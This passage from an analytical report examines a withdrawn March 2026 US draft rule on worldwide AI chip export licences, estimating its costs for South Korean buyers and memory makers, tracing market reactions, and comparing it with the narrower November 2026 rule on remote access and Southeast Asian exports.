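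Compliance would also have cost small projects more relative to their size. A center with 2,000 GB300s would cost about $230 million if chips were again 60 percent of the total. A compliance team costing $1 million a year would add about 0.4 percent of that amount annually, compared with 0.02 percent for a center with 50,000 chips. A smaller buyer could have saved money by hiring outside lawyers for each application, but it would probably have had less experience with US export rules than a large cloud provider.

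## Reports from South Korea and other large buyers

South Korea had much more at stake in the draft rule than Vietnam or Turkey. Nvidia had promised the South Korean government and some of the country's biggest companies more than 260,000 AI chips, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix made memory for AI accelerators. The Korean buyers would have needed licenses, and their government would probably have had to make security promises. The buyers would have owed matching investment only if US officials had added their orders together. Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell about 2 percent on the first trading day after Bloomberg's report, but both had moved by around 10 percent on each of the previous two days because of the war with Iran. Officials and buyers in Europe, India and Japan seem to have said very little in public about the draft.

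### The chips Nvidia promised South Korea

Nvidia announced its Korean deals on October 31, 2025, while Jensen Huang was in the country for a meeting of business leaders. The deals cover more than 260,000 Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 Blackwell AI chips* (2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025) names the Korean parties as the science ministry, Samsung, Hyundai Motor Group and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, and at Data Gravity's price of about $69,000 each, 260,000 of them would cost about $18 billion.

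The government had aimed for 50,000 chips by the end of the decade. The Korea Herald's editorial *South Korea's AI test* said the larger number would put the country behind only the United States and China in computing capacity, and gave part of the credit to political support from Washington. Under the draft, Korean buyers would have needed that support again for every large order.

If the four parties shared the chips equally, each would get about 65,000. The actual shares may differ, but one party could reach 200,000 only if the other three split about 60,000. Each order therefore probably fell between the draft's thresholds of 1,000 and 200,000 chips. Under the draft as Bloomberg described it, all four would have needed preclearance and a license, and might have had to admit US inspectors. As Reuters described it, a buyer of up to 100,000 chips would also have needed security assurances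 from its government. For the science ministry's chips, the South Korean government would have had to give those assurances for its own purchase.

The pledge could have triggered the investment condition if officials had counted chips by country. Bloomberg described a threshold for one company's chips in one country, which none of the four was likely to reach. Alper and Nellis of Reuters referred more loosely to conditions on "foreign nations" for exports of 200,000 chips or more. If that meant a national total, South Korea would have been over the limit. Matching the price of the chips one-to-one would then have required $18 billion of investment in the United States. If the Korean side had recovered 90 percent of that, it would have lost $1.8 billion. But Reuters reported that security guarantees could replace the investment, and South Korea, as a close military ally, could probably have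 offered acceptable ones.

The purchases were also planned over five years, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea fast-tracks GPU imports, eyes major rollout of domestic chips*. That works out at about 52,000 chips a year. Buyers would have had to apply for licenses repeatedly, and Washington could have changed its terms between orders. Chips that arrived before a rule took effect would have needed no license under it, so South Korea had an advantage in already importing them as fast as it could.

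The vice-minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said in December that changes in chip prices would not alter the purchase plans. This suggests that the government would have accepted some extra cost from licensing. It also weakened the government's bargaining position, because a buyer that will pay almost any price can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. The government did have a partial alternative in Korean-made neural processing units, chips specialized for AI, which Ryu said it would start using in public-sector and industrial projects in 2026. If these chips can run finished models well enough, the government could reserve its Nvidia chips for training.

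Nvidia depended far less on South Korea than South Korea did on Nvidia. At Data Gravity's price, 52,000 chips a year would bring Nvidia about $3.6 billion, or 1.7 percent of its fiscal 2026 revenue. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 50,000-chip data center, a three-month license review would have cost one Korean buyer with 65,000 chips $75 million if it had paid only for the building, or $187 million if it had also paid for the chips.

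Another Korean project became public on March 16, three days after the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. Shinsegae, a Korean retail group, and Reflection AI, an American startup backed by Nvidia, signed a memorandum of understanding for a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea. It would be the largest AI data center there, according to GMT8 Press's *The United States is accelerating the export of artificial intelligence technology* (2026). At Just Security's estimate of 35,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, it could hold about 87,500 chips, worth $6 billion. The draft would have required preclearance for the project but not a matching investment.

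The two companies had presumably negotiated while Washington was reviewing the draft. They may have expected to get a license or doubted that the rule would take effect. They also had little to lose by signing a memorandum, which is a small commitment. The Wall Street Journal's report on the project, summarized for traders in Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA)-backed AI startup to spend billions on Korea data center* (2026), described the Trump administration as using AI chips and models for diplomacy and to strengthen US allies. The draft would also have let the administration use those chips to pressure allies.

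### What allies stood to lose

Alper and Nellis noted that the draft would have been the first attempt to regulate the flow of AI chips to US allies and partners since the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have let Korean companies buy as many chips as they liked while competitors in much of Asia faced a cap. When the Biden administration announced it in January 2025, the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily presented it as good news in *US AI Chip Export Restrictions... A Boon for Korea's GPU Acquisition*.

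In The Asia Business Daily's *No Export Restrictions for US Allies like Korea*, from the same month, someone in the industry predicted that the next US administration, under Trump, might bring in stricter semiconductor export policies than Biden's. Song Sang-hoon, a senior official at the science ministry, said that with nationalism growing worldwide, the government had to look carefully at anything affecting the smooth supply of AI chips.

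By April 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Trump Considers Revising Three-Tier AI Chip Export Controls...Linking to Trade Negotiations* had reported that agreements between governments might replace the tiers, which would let Washington use chips as leverage in other talks. When BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May, an English-language article on the Korean portal Daum was headlined *Trump's AI chip export controls could go either way for Korea*. The idea of negotiating over chips therefore predated the March 2026 draft, which added the investment condition.

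How much allies stood to lose under the draft depends on the baseline. The table shows two possible baselines, the AI Diffusion Rule as the Biden administration wrote it and the conditions buyers faced in March 2026.

| Country | AI Diffusion Rule as written | In practice, March 2026 | Under the draft, above 1,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom | No limit | Usually no license | Preclearance and license |
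| Poland, India, Malaysia, Thailand | National cap | Usually no license | Preclearance and license |
| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia | National cap | License | Preclearance and license |

Compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, the allies in the first row would have lost the most, going from unlimited access to case-by-case review, while the countries in the second row would at least have been rid of their caps. In practice, however, companies in both South Korea and India could usually buy chips without a license, so both countries would have lost that access. The Korean advantage that the newspaper welcomed in January 2025 never materialized, because the Commerce Department announced that May, before the caps on other countries took effect, that it would not enforce them.

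The draft, as reporters described it, did not promise allies any preference. Officials judging each application on its facts would probably still have approved a South Korean order faster than one from a country with closer ties to China. But a company in Seoul would have had to plan its data center without knowing whether it would get faster approval.

Comments from Korean officials on the draft itself are hard to find, though officials may have raised their concerns privately. Korean journalists were much more specific in November, after BIS had published a narrower rule. *美 AI 대중봉쇄 강화...韓 AIDC, 中고객 못 받는다* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper Edaily, explained that South Korean data centers would need US permission to give Chinese customers more than a certain amount of computing power. It discussed Naver and SK Telecom, two of the country's main technology companies.

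### Samsung and SK Hynix as suppliers

AI accelerators need to read and write data very fast, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to the processor. SK Hynix had become Nvidia's dominant HBM supplier, and Samsung was trying to catch up, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026).

Press accounts of the draft mentioned no license requirement for memory chips, but South Korea's two main memory makers could still have lost sales if Nvidia and AMD had built fewer accelerators. SK Hynix was especially exposed. By August 2025, US revenue had risen to nearly 70 percent of its total sales, mostly because of Nvidia, according to QOSHE's *Nvidia Export Curbs Cloud South Korea's Chip Outlook, Fueling China's AI Ambitions* (2026). The article, copied from the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat, warned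 that any sustained disruption to Nvidia's worldwide shipments could endanger SK Hynix's growth.

If Nvidia's shipments fell by 10 percent and all of SK Hynix's US revenue fell by the same share, SK Hynix would lose 7 percent of its sales. The real loss would be smaller because some of that revenue does not depend on Nvidia. A 10 percent fall was also unlikely in 2026, because Nvidia could have sold a delayed buyer's chips to the next customer, and SK Hynix would have sold the same amount of memory.

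A license review would also have come late in the production process. Nvidia has to buy memory before it can finish an accelerator, so SK Hynix would already have sold the memory in any accelerator under review. The delay would have affected SK Hynix only if Nvidia had expected weaker sales and reduced its next orders.

The Diplomat's March 18 article dealt with US controls on sales to China. These can do more lasting damage than slow licensing elsewhere, because they can close a market for years and encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The article described Huawei's older Ascend 910B as a workable substitute in China for Nvidia's A100, and said that Baidu and Tencent were reportedly moving to Chinese processors. It also pointed to a long-term risk that Korean memory would no longer be compatible with the systems used in countries that choose Chinese AI technology. The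 March draft could have added to that risk only if it had led buyers outside China to switch to Chinese technology.

In January 2026, two months before the draft became public, South Korea's government made a similar distinction between direct and indirect effects. After the United States put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo said the immediate impact on Korean companies would be limited. The tariff applied to Nvidia and AMD chips but not to the memory chips that Korean companies mainly export, according to LexisNexis' *South Korea says U.S. chip tariff to have limited immediate impact* (2026). The same reasoning applies to the draft, although a license system could have blocked some chip sales entirely.

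Samsung announced on March 19 that it would spend more than 110 trillion won ($73.3 billion) on chip capacity and research in 2026, 22 percent more than in 2025. Companies rarely settle budgets of that size in a few days, so Samsung had probably done much of the planning before the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13. Samsung evidently still expected demand for AI memory to grow. But because the announcement came after the withdrawal, it does not show what Samsung would have done if the rule had gone ahead.

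### Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares

Bloomberg published its report in the early hours of Friday, March 6, Seoul time, about half a day after the Korean stock market had closed, so Korean investors could first react that day. In the table, the figures for March 4 and 5 come from Ordonez (2026), *South Korean Shares Slide on Oil Surge*, and those for March 6 come from Financial News (2026), *KOSPI Swings Over 200 Points in a Day, Ends Flat*. The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index.

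| Date | KOSPI | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 4 | −12.06% | −11.69% | −9.16% |
| Thursday, March 5 | +9.63% | +11.15% | +10.95% |
| Friday, March 6 | +0.02% | −1.77% | −1.81% |

The war with Iran caused most of the turmoil. South Korea gets about 70 percent of its crude oil from the Middle East, according to Fortune (2026), and Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The KOSPI had its worst day since 2008 on March 4 and recovered most of the loss the next day as oil prices stabilized. Both moves came before anyone in Seoul could have read about the draft.

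On the morning of March 6, Samsung was down 3.9 percent and SK Hynix 4.4 percent. Both recovered more than half of that by the close. *South Korean Shares End Nearly Flat* (Ordonez, 2026) gives SK Hynix's loss as 2.13 percent, slightly more than Financial News does. Ordonez's figures for Hyundai Motor and the battery maker LG Energy Solution also differ slightly, so she may have recorded the prices just before they were final.

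That day's trading showed some sign of a problem specific to chip companies. The KOSPI ended flat, Hyundai Motor and LG Energy Solution rose, and both memory makers did about 1.8 percentage points worse than the index. The draft may have contributed, but the overnight fall in US chip shares, including the American memory maker Micron, may have too. Some investors may also have taken profits after gains of 11 percent. Financial News attributed the market's early losses to oil prices, the exchange rate and a pullback from the previous day's gains. Neither the paper nor Ordonez mentioned the draft.

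Even if the draft caused the whole gap, investors did not expect much damage. If SK Hynix's value moves in line with its sales, a 1.8 percent loss corresponds to a lasting drop of about 2.6 percent in its US revenue. As with Nvidia, the share price may also have moved little because investors doubted the rule would take effect.

The KOSPI fell another 5.96 percent on Monday, March 9. The Asia Business Daily's *Reeling from 'War and Oil Price Shock'... KOSPI Closes Down 5.96%* attributed the fall to the war and the oil price shock. US chip shares rose later that day, after the Seoul market had closed and oil had begun falling from its peak. By March 11 the KOSPI was back above its March 6 close, based on the opening figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Volatility Continues in Korean Stock Market; Both Indexes Remain Steady* (2026). As in New York, the recovery came before the draft's withdrawal.

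### Europe, India and Japan

European coverage came mainly from the trade press. *AI chips for investment in the US*, from the Polish technology business site Brandsit, described the draft as a "pay-for-access" model that would end unconditional exemptions for allies. That description was more accurate for Germany than for Poland, which the AI Diffusion Rule had placed in the middle tier with a national cap. The draft would have treated all EU members alike instead of putting them in different tiers, as the earlier rule had.

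The article emphasized the investment condition, as did much of the coverage elsewhere. A European company that wanted 300,000 chips could have avoided the condition by putting half of them in France and half in Germany, which would have kept it below 200,000 in each country. A Korean company could have split its chips this way only by building abroad, which would not have helped a government that wanted the computing power at home. However, splitting a cluster between countries makes it harder to train one large model on all the chips, because data takes longer to travel between the sites.

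Capacity included Europe in its warning about national AI plans and called Nvidia's chips "irreplaceable" for now, but it quoted no official and named no national project. The Fudan University analysts used Nscale's plan to supply Microsoft as their British example, and that plan would have required no matching investment. Both sources were outsiders, so their expectations are weaker evidence than a statement from a company that had chips on order.

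In India, Asianet Newsable relayed Bloomberg's report on March 6 as news about Nvidia and AMD. Indian buyers could usually buy chips without a license, and the draft would have ended that for large orders. Japan was in the same position as South Korea and just as preoccupied with oil. Fortune reported that Japan gets close to 90 percent of its crude from the Middle East and that its Nikkei 225 share index had fallen about 10 percent since the war began.

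### Malaysia and Thailand

Worldwide licensing might have been better for Malaysia and Thailand than an earlier US plan. In July 2025 the Trump administration was planning to lift the global controls and restrict AI chip exports to these two countries instead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Plans to Restrict AI Chip Exports to Thailand and Malaysia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. US officials worried that companies there would pass chips on to China. Under that plan, a cloud provider in Malaysia would have needed a license while its competitors in South Korea or India did not, so it could have lost customers to them. The March draft would have applied the same requirement to all of them.

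When the United States returned to the targeted approach in November, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the new controls would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centers in Southeast Asia. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, with effects on Thailand and Indonesia too, according to 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, on the Korean news site inews24. A few days earlier, Malaysia's government had said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips.

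Ong's forecast can't be applied directly to the March draft, because the November rule also limits how much computing power foreign data centers can provide to Chinese companies over the internet without a US license. That limit threatens the income of data centers that already have their chips. Press accounts of the draft mentioned no such limit. Under the draft, a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers would have had more trouble expanding, but it could probably have kept its existing business.

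## What happened after the withdrawal

Nvidia's shares rose on the first trading day after the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule, but the gain was no larger than a normal day's movement and coincided with a major company event. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 was much narrower than the draft. It added license requirements for five countries and for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and its summary contains no investment condition. Commentators who doubted the draft would take effect were right. Most of the March predictions about costs, delays and lost sales remain untested because no buyer had to comply with the draft.

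### Why the Commerce Department withdrew the draft

On Friday, March 13, the White House budget office updated its website to show that the review by other departments had ended and that the rule was no longer pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Reuters reporter Freifeld noted in her first story that the office gave no reason in the posting. A US official later said that the text had only ever been a draft and that all the discussions described in earlier news reports "were preliminary".

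A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve global AI supremacy while protecting national security. This was an informed guess, but it fits the split between the Commerce Department and the White House that Axios had reported. The withdrawal also came one day after the deadline for other departments' comments, so their objections may have contributed to it.

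People familiar with the draft also told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome, the same complaint the Commerce Department had made about the AI Diffusion Rule.

The withdrawal did not rule out a similar proposal. A department can submit a new version of a rule after withdrawing it from White House review, and the official said the text "remains a draft." Foreign buyers no longer faced the terms that Bloomberg and Reuters had described, but they still did not know what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

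### Whether Nvidia's shares rose on the news

Nvidia's share price rose 1.65 percent, from $180.25 at the close on Friday, March 13 to $183.22 at the close on Monday, March 16. The gain added about $73 billion to the company's market value and left the share price 18 cents above its close on March 4, the day before Bloomberg first reported on the draft.

Most investors could not react until Monday. Bloomberg Government published its story on the withdrawal at 8:01 p.m. Washington time on Friday, four hours after the stock market closed. Reuters had reported the withdrawal earlier that day, possibly before the close, so some traders may already have acted on it.

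The withdrawal may have helped Nvidia's shares on Monday, but there is little reason to credit it with the whole gain. Nvidia's annual GTC conference, where it presents new products, opened the same day. The gain was also within Nvidia's normal daily variation, and given the beta from the event study, a 0.7 percent rise in the S&P 500 would be enough to explain it.

A large rebound would have been surprising anyway, because the shares had already recovered from their early March falls.

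### The export program and the May guidance

On March 16, the Commerce Department invited companies to propose export packages under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025. Under his order, groups of companies propose a complete set of American AI technology for foreign customers, including chips, cloud services, AI models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

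The program gave companies help selling American AI technology abroad, while the draft rule would have put conditions on the buyers. The timing, one working day after the withdrawal, suited the White House official's argument that the draft did not fit a policy of encouraging exports. However, the program did not settle who needed a license. Trump's order requires the companies to comply with US export controls, so a package for a country with a license requirement would still need one.

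BIS (2026) next clarified, in guidance dated May 31, that exporters still needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applied even if the chips went elsewhere, such as to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The requirement dated from November 2023, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

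The guidance addressed a misunderstanding that the Trump administration had helped create. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter could have concluded that only the buyer's location mattered. BIS explained that the announcement did not cover the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers because it predated the rule.

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian cloud provider could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer that could not have imported them.

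### Whom the November rule covers

BIS released an interim final rule on November 16 to restrict this kind of rental. It took effect on publication in the Federal Register three days later. Johnson explains that the "interim final" form let the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process, including public comment before the rule took effect. Companies can still comment until January 19, 2027.

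BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data center that supplies "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The data center can be anywhere, and a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. Officials will judge applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products.

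A data center that already supplied such customers has 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it keeps supplying them without one, it could face export restrictions. An operator that bought its chips for other customers may also need a license if it later starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese ones.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. That many GB300s is fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, worth about $14 million at Data Gravity's price. Garcia Herrero (2026) comments in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

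Only the computing power that goes to customers from the restricted countries counts toward the limit. A data center with 50,000 GB300s could rent out 150 of them to a Chinese company without crossing it. But BIS adds up the computing power of data centers linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among connected sites. A company could have avoided the March draft's top threshold more easily, by spreading its chips over several countries.

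The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that companies will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

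This exemption spares American cloud providers the licenses they would have needed for their foreign sites under the draft. In the five added countries, the licensing burden now falls on their competitors. The restriction on serving Chinese customers still applies to the American providers.

The rule removed a legal uncertainty for buyers in most other countries by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide license requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and kept a few provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for companies that manufacture chips.

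The table compares the rule with press accounts of the March draft.

| Subject | March draft | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where buyers need a license | Almost everywhere | The older country groups and five added countries |
| American companies' own sites abroad | License | Exempt in the five added countries, with reporting |
| Supplying computing power to Chinese companies | No limit reported | License above about 200 GB300s |
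| Government assurances | Required for some large orders | None in the rule's summary |
| Matching investment | Above 200,000 GB300s in one country | None in the rule's summary |

Morrison Foerster's overview of the rule does not mention an investment condition either. The rule still puts economic pressure on governments, because the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions and further license requirements if a country tolerates evasion. The stated aim of this pressure is to stop diversion rather than to attract money to American data centers.

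A third set of changes concerns chip design. According to Garcia Herrero, manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a license for advanced chips designed in China or in the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Reporters had not described a similar requirement in the March draft.

In its press release, the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) stated that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS had written the March draft itself. This change supports the former official's account of differing views, although it does not show which officials had opposed the draft.

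### How markets and companies reacted in November

Shares in Southeast Asian data center companies fell sharply on Tuesday, November 17. Latiff and Kok (2026) reported for Reuters in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* that YTL Power, a Malaysian company that builds AI infrastructure with Nvidia, lost nearly 10 percent and its parent, YTL Corp, lost 8 percent. Two smaller Malaysian companies that work on data center infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20 percent, according to *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (International Business Times, 2026).

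Companies further from the data centers mostly lost less. Frontken, which services chip factories, fell 4 percent, and the Singaporean chip-testing company AEM fell 2.9 percent. But several suppliers of materials, power equipment and cooling systems in Japan and Taiwan fell more than 5 percent.

These falls were much larger than any loss in Nvidia's or AMD's closing prices on March 5. One reason is that the November rule was final and would take effect within days, whereas Bloomberg had warned in March that officials might shelve the draft. Another is that the Malaysian companies depend heavily on data centers in one region. Nvidia can sell a chip intended for Malaysia to a customer elsewhere, but a contractor that builds data centers in Malaysia cannot easily replace a canceled project.

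The companies' prospects depend partly on how many of their customers are Chinese. Analysts at MBSB Bank expected longer licensing and customer checks for sites that rely on Chinese AI companies or on rental arrangements with unclear ownership. Garcia Herrero, an economist, writes that Chinese companies dominate the market for renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centers. Her article's title lists financiers and Chinese AI companies among the losers, since lenders have money tied up in buildings that may now attract fewer tenants.

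Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). This total suggests that the draft's brief appearance in March had not deterred investors, but by late November investors and lenders were reassessing the risks of such projects.

Singapore's government responded more cautiously, saying it was studying the rule, contacting affected companies and asking US authorities about its scope. It also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

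On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. This is the most direct evidence so far that the rule is delaying projects. However, the pause came only two weeks after the new rule, and Nvidia may just have needed time to check its customers and apply for licenses, so it does not show how long normal reviews will take.

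More controls may follow. Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that US lawmakers wanted to include several export control measures in the annual defense bill.

### Why Jensen Huang's resignation complicates the picture

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, had come under scrutiny for possible illegal diversion of chips to China.

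*It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell more than 14 percent when trading opened that day, then recovered to a loss of about 7 percent. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reported that the company had lost about $800 billion in market value that week. Because the shares were moving by several percent within minutes, random variation could have hidden an even larger effect in mid-November than in March.

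Other news about Nvidia continued to arrive. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* that investors had to judge Colette Kress, the finance chief who took over as interim chief executive. President Trump's comment that a push to bring Huang back "isn't a bad idea" was also in the news on the day BIS released the rule, according to Combs (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. Nvidia then filed its quarterly results at 4:20 p.m. on November 17, so its share price the next day also reflected those results.

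The resignation also makes the falls in Southeast Asia harder to interpret. Latiff and Kok wrote that the region's data center and chip companies had been expecting closer scrutiny since the reports about Huang and Megaspeed. If their shares had already fallen for this reason, the losses on November 17 understate the rule's effect. The losses could also overstate it if some investors sold because they feared criminal investigations or further action by Congress. Still, the steepest reported falls were at companies directly involved in Malaysian data centers, which suggests that the rule caused much of the decline.

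It is also unclear how much the scandal influenced the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that Huang's exit had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. But officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page rule in four days. Wiley's lawyers called it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster wrote that people had generally anticipated some of its changes. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

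### Predictions that came true

The White House official who told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's views gave investors the best guidance. Investors would have done well by ignoring the draft's terms and considering only whether it would be withdrawn.

AMD warned in February that the rules replacing the AI Diffusion Rule might require new licenses, and the November rule requires them for five countries. AMD also warned of shipment delays, and Nvidia's reported suspension in Southeast Asia is an early example.

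Martindale of Tom's Hardware had written that the US government might change its terms again at any time. It did so twice within eight months. In July, BIS dropped the license requirement for many buyers in the United Arab Emirates, and in November it introduced one for Malaysia and four other countries. Even without the March draft, a company planning a data center over several years would have had good reason to worry about such changes.

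On March 5, the Commerce Department said it was discussing how to turn its Gulf agreements into formal policy. The July rule did this for some Emirati buyers but did not extend the terms to the rest of the world.

### Predictions that failed

BIS repealed the worldwide licensing requirement in November, so the return to worldwide licensing that the industry source meant by calling the draft "diffusion 2.0" did not happen. Brandsit's warning that allies would lose their unconditional exemptions did not come true either. A South Korean or German company can still usually buy Nvidia chips without a license, as long as it is not Chinese-owned and does not supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

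Phillips had argued in March that investors were already pricing in tighter controls, citing a 1.7 percent decline in Nvidia's shares since the start of the year. On March 16, the first trading day after the withdrawal, the shares were still down about 1.8 percent for the year. If the draft had caused the decline, its withdrawal should have reversed more of it. Investors may still have been worried about other controls, but the small decline Phillips cited was poor evidence of this.

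Analysts' price targets also look too optimistic so far, for reasons that have little to do with the draft. In early March the average 12-month target for Nvidia was about $265. According to Tangermann, the shares were down more than 14 percent for the year on November 12, which put them at about $160. The 12 months do not end until March 2027, and the November fall followed a scandal that analysts could not have predicted from the draft rule.

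### Predictions that were never tested

Shilov's warning that chips would become twice as expensive depended on buyers making matching investments, which no buyer had to do under the draft. The cost model's much lower estimates are also untested. The Emirati agreement remains the only real example of matching investment.

Phillips' prediction that waiting for licenses would drive buyers to Huawei was not properly tested either. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on November 17, up 103 percent from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This was more than half of its revenue for all of fiscal 2026. Customers kept buying its chips through eight months of uncertainty about export rules, but most of them did not have to wait for a license, so the figure does not show what they would have done under the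 draft.

Nvidia's forecasts are more relevant to the November rule because the company issued them after BIS released it. Nvidia expected $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, without any sales of data center processors to China. It also raised its fiscal 2028 growth forecast to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The company evidently did not expect the new licenses to reduce its total sales much. This fits the view that Nvidia could sell a delayed buyer's chips to someone else, but worldwide licensing would have affected many more buyers at once.

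Southeast Asia and Brazil now offer a test of how delays affect foreign data centers. The March warnings about long waits will look exaggerated if companies there obtain licenses within a few weeks, and more realistic if Nvidia's suspension lasts for months. The test is limited because officials see a high risk of diversion in these five countries and would probably have reviewed an order from Germany or Japan faster.

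It is also still unclear whether Washington wanted to use licenses as leverage over allies, as Khan suspected. The administration withdrew the draft before any government had to negotiate under it. The November rule leaves out most close allies, which suggests that officials were more concerned about diversion by then. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, so allied governments still have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.
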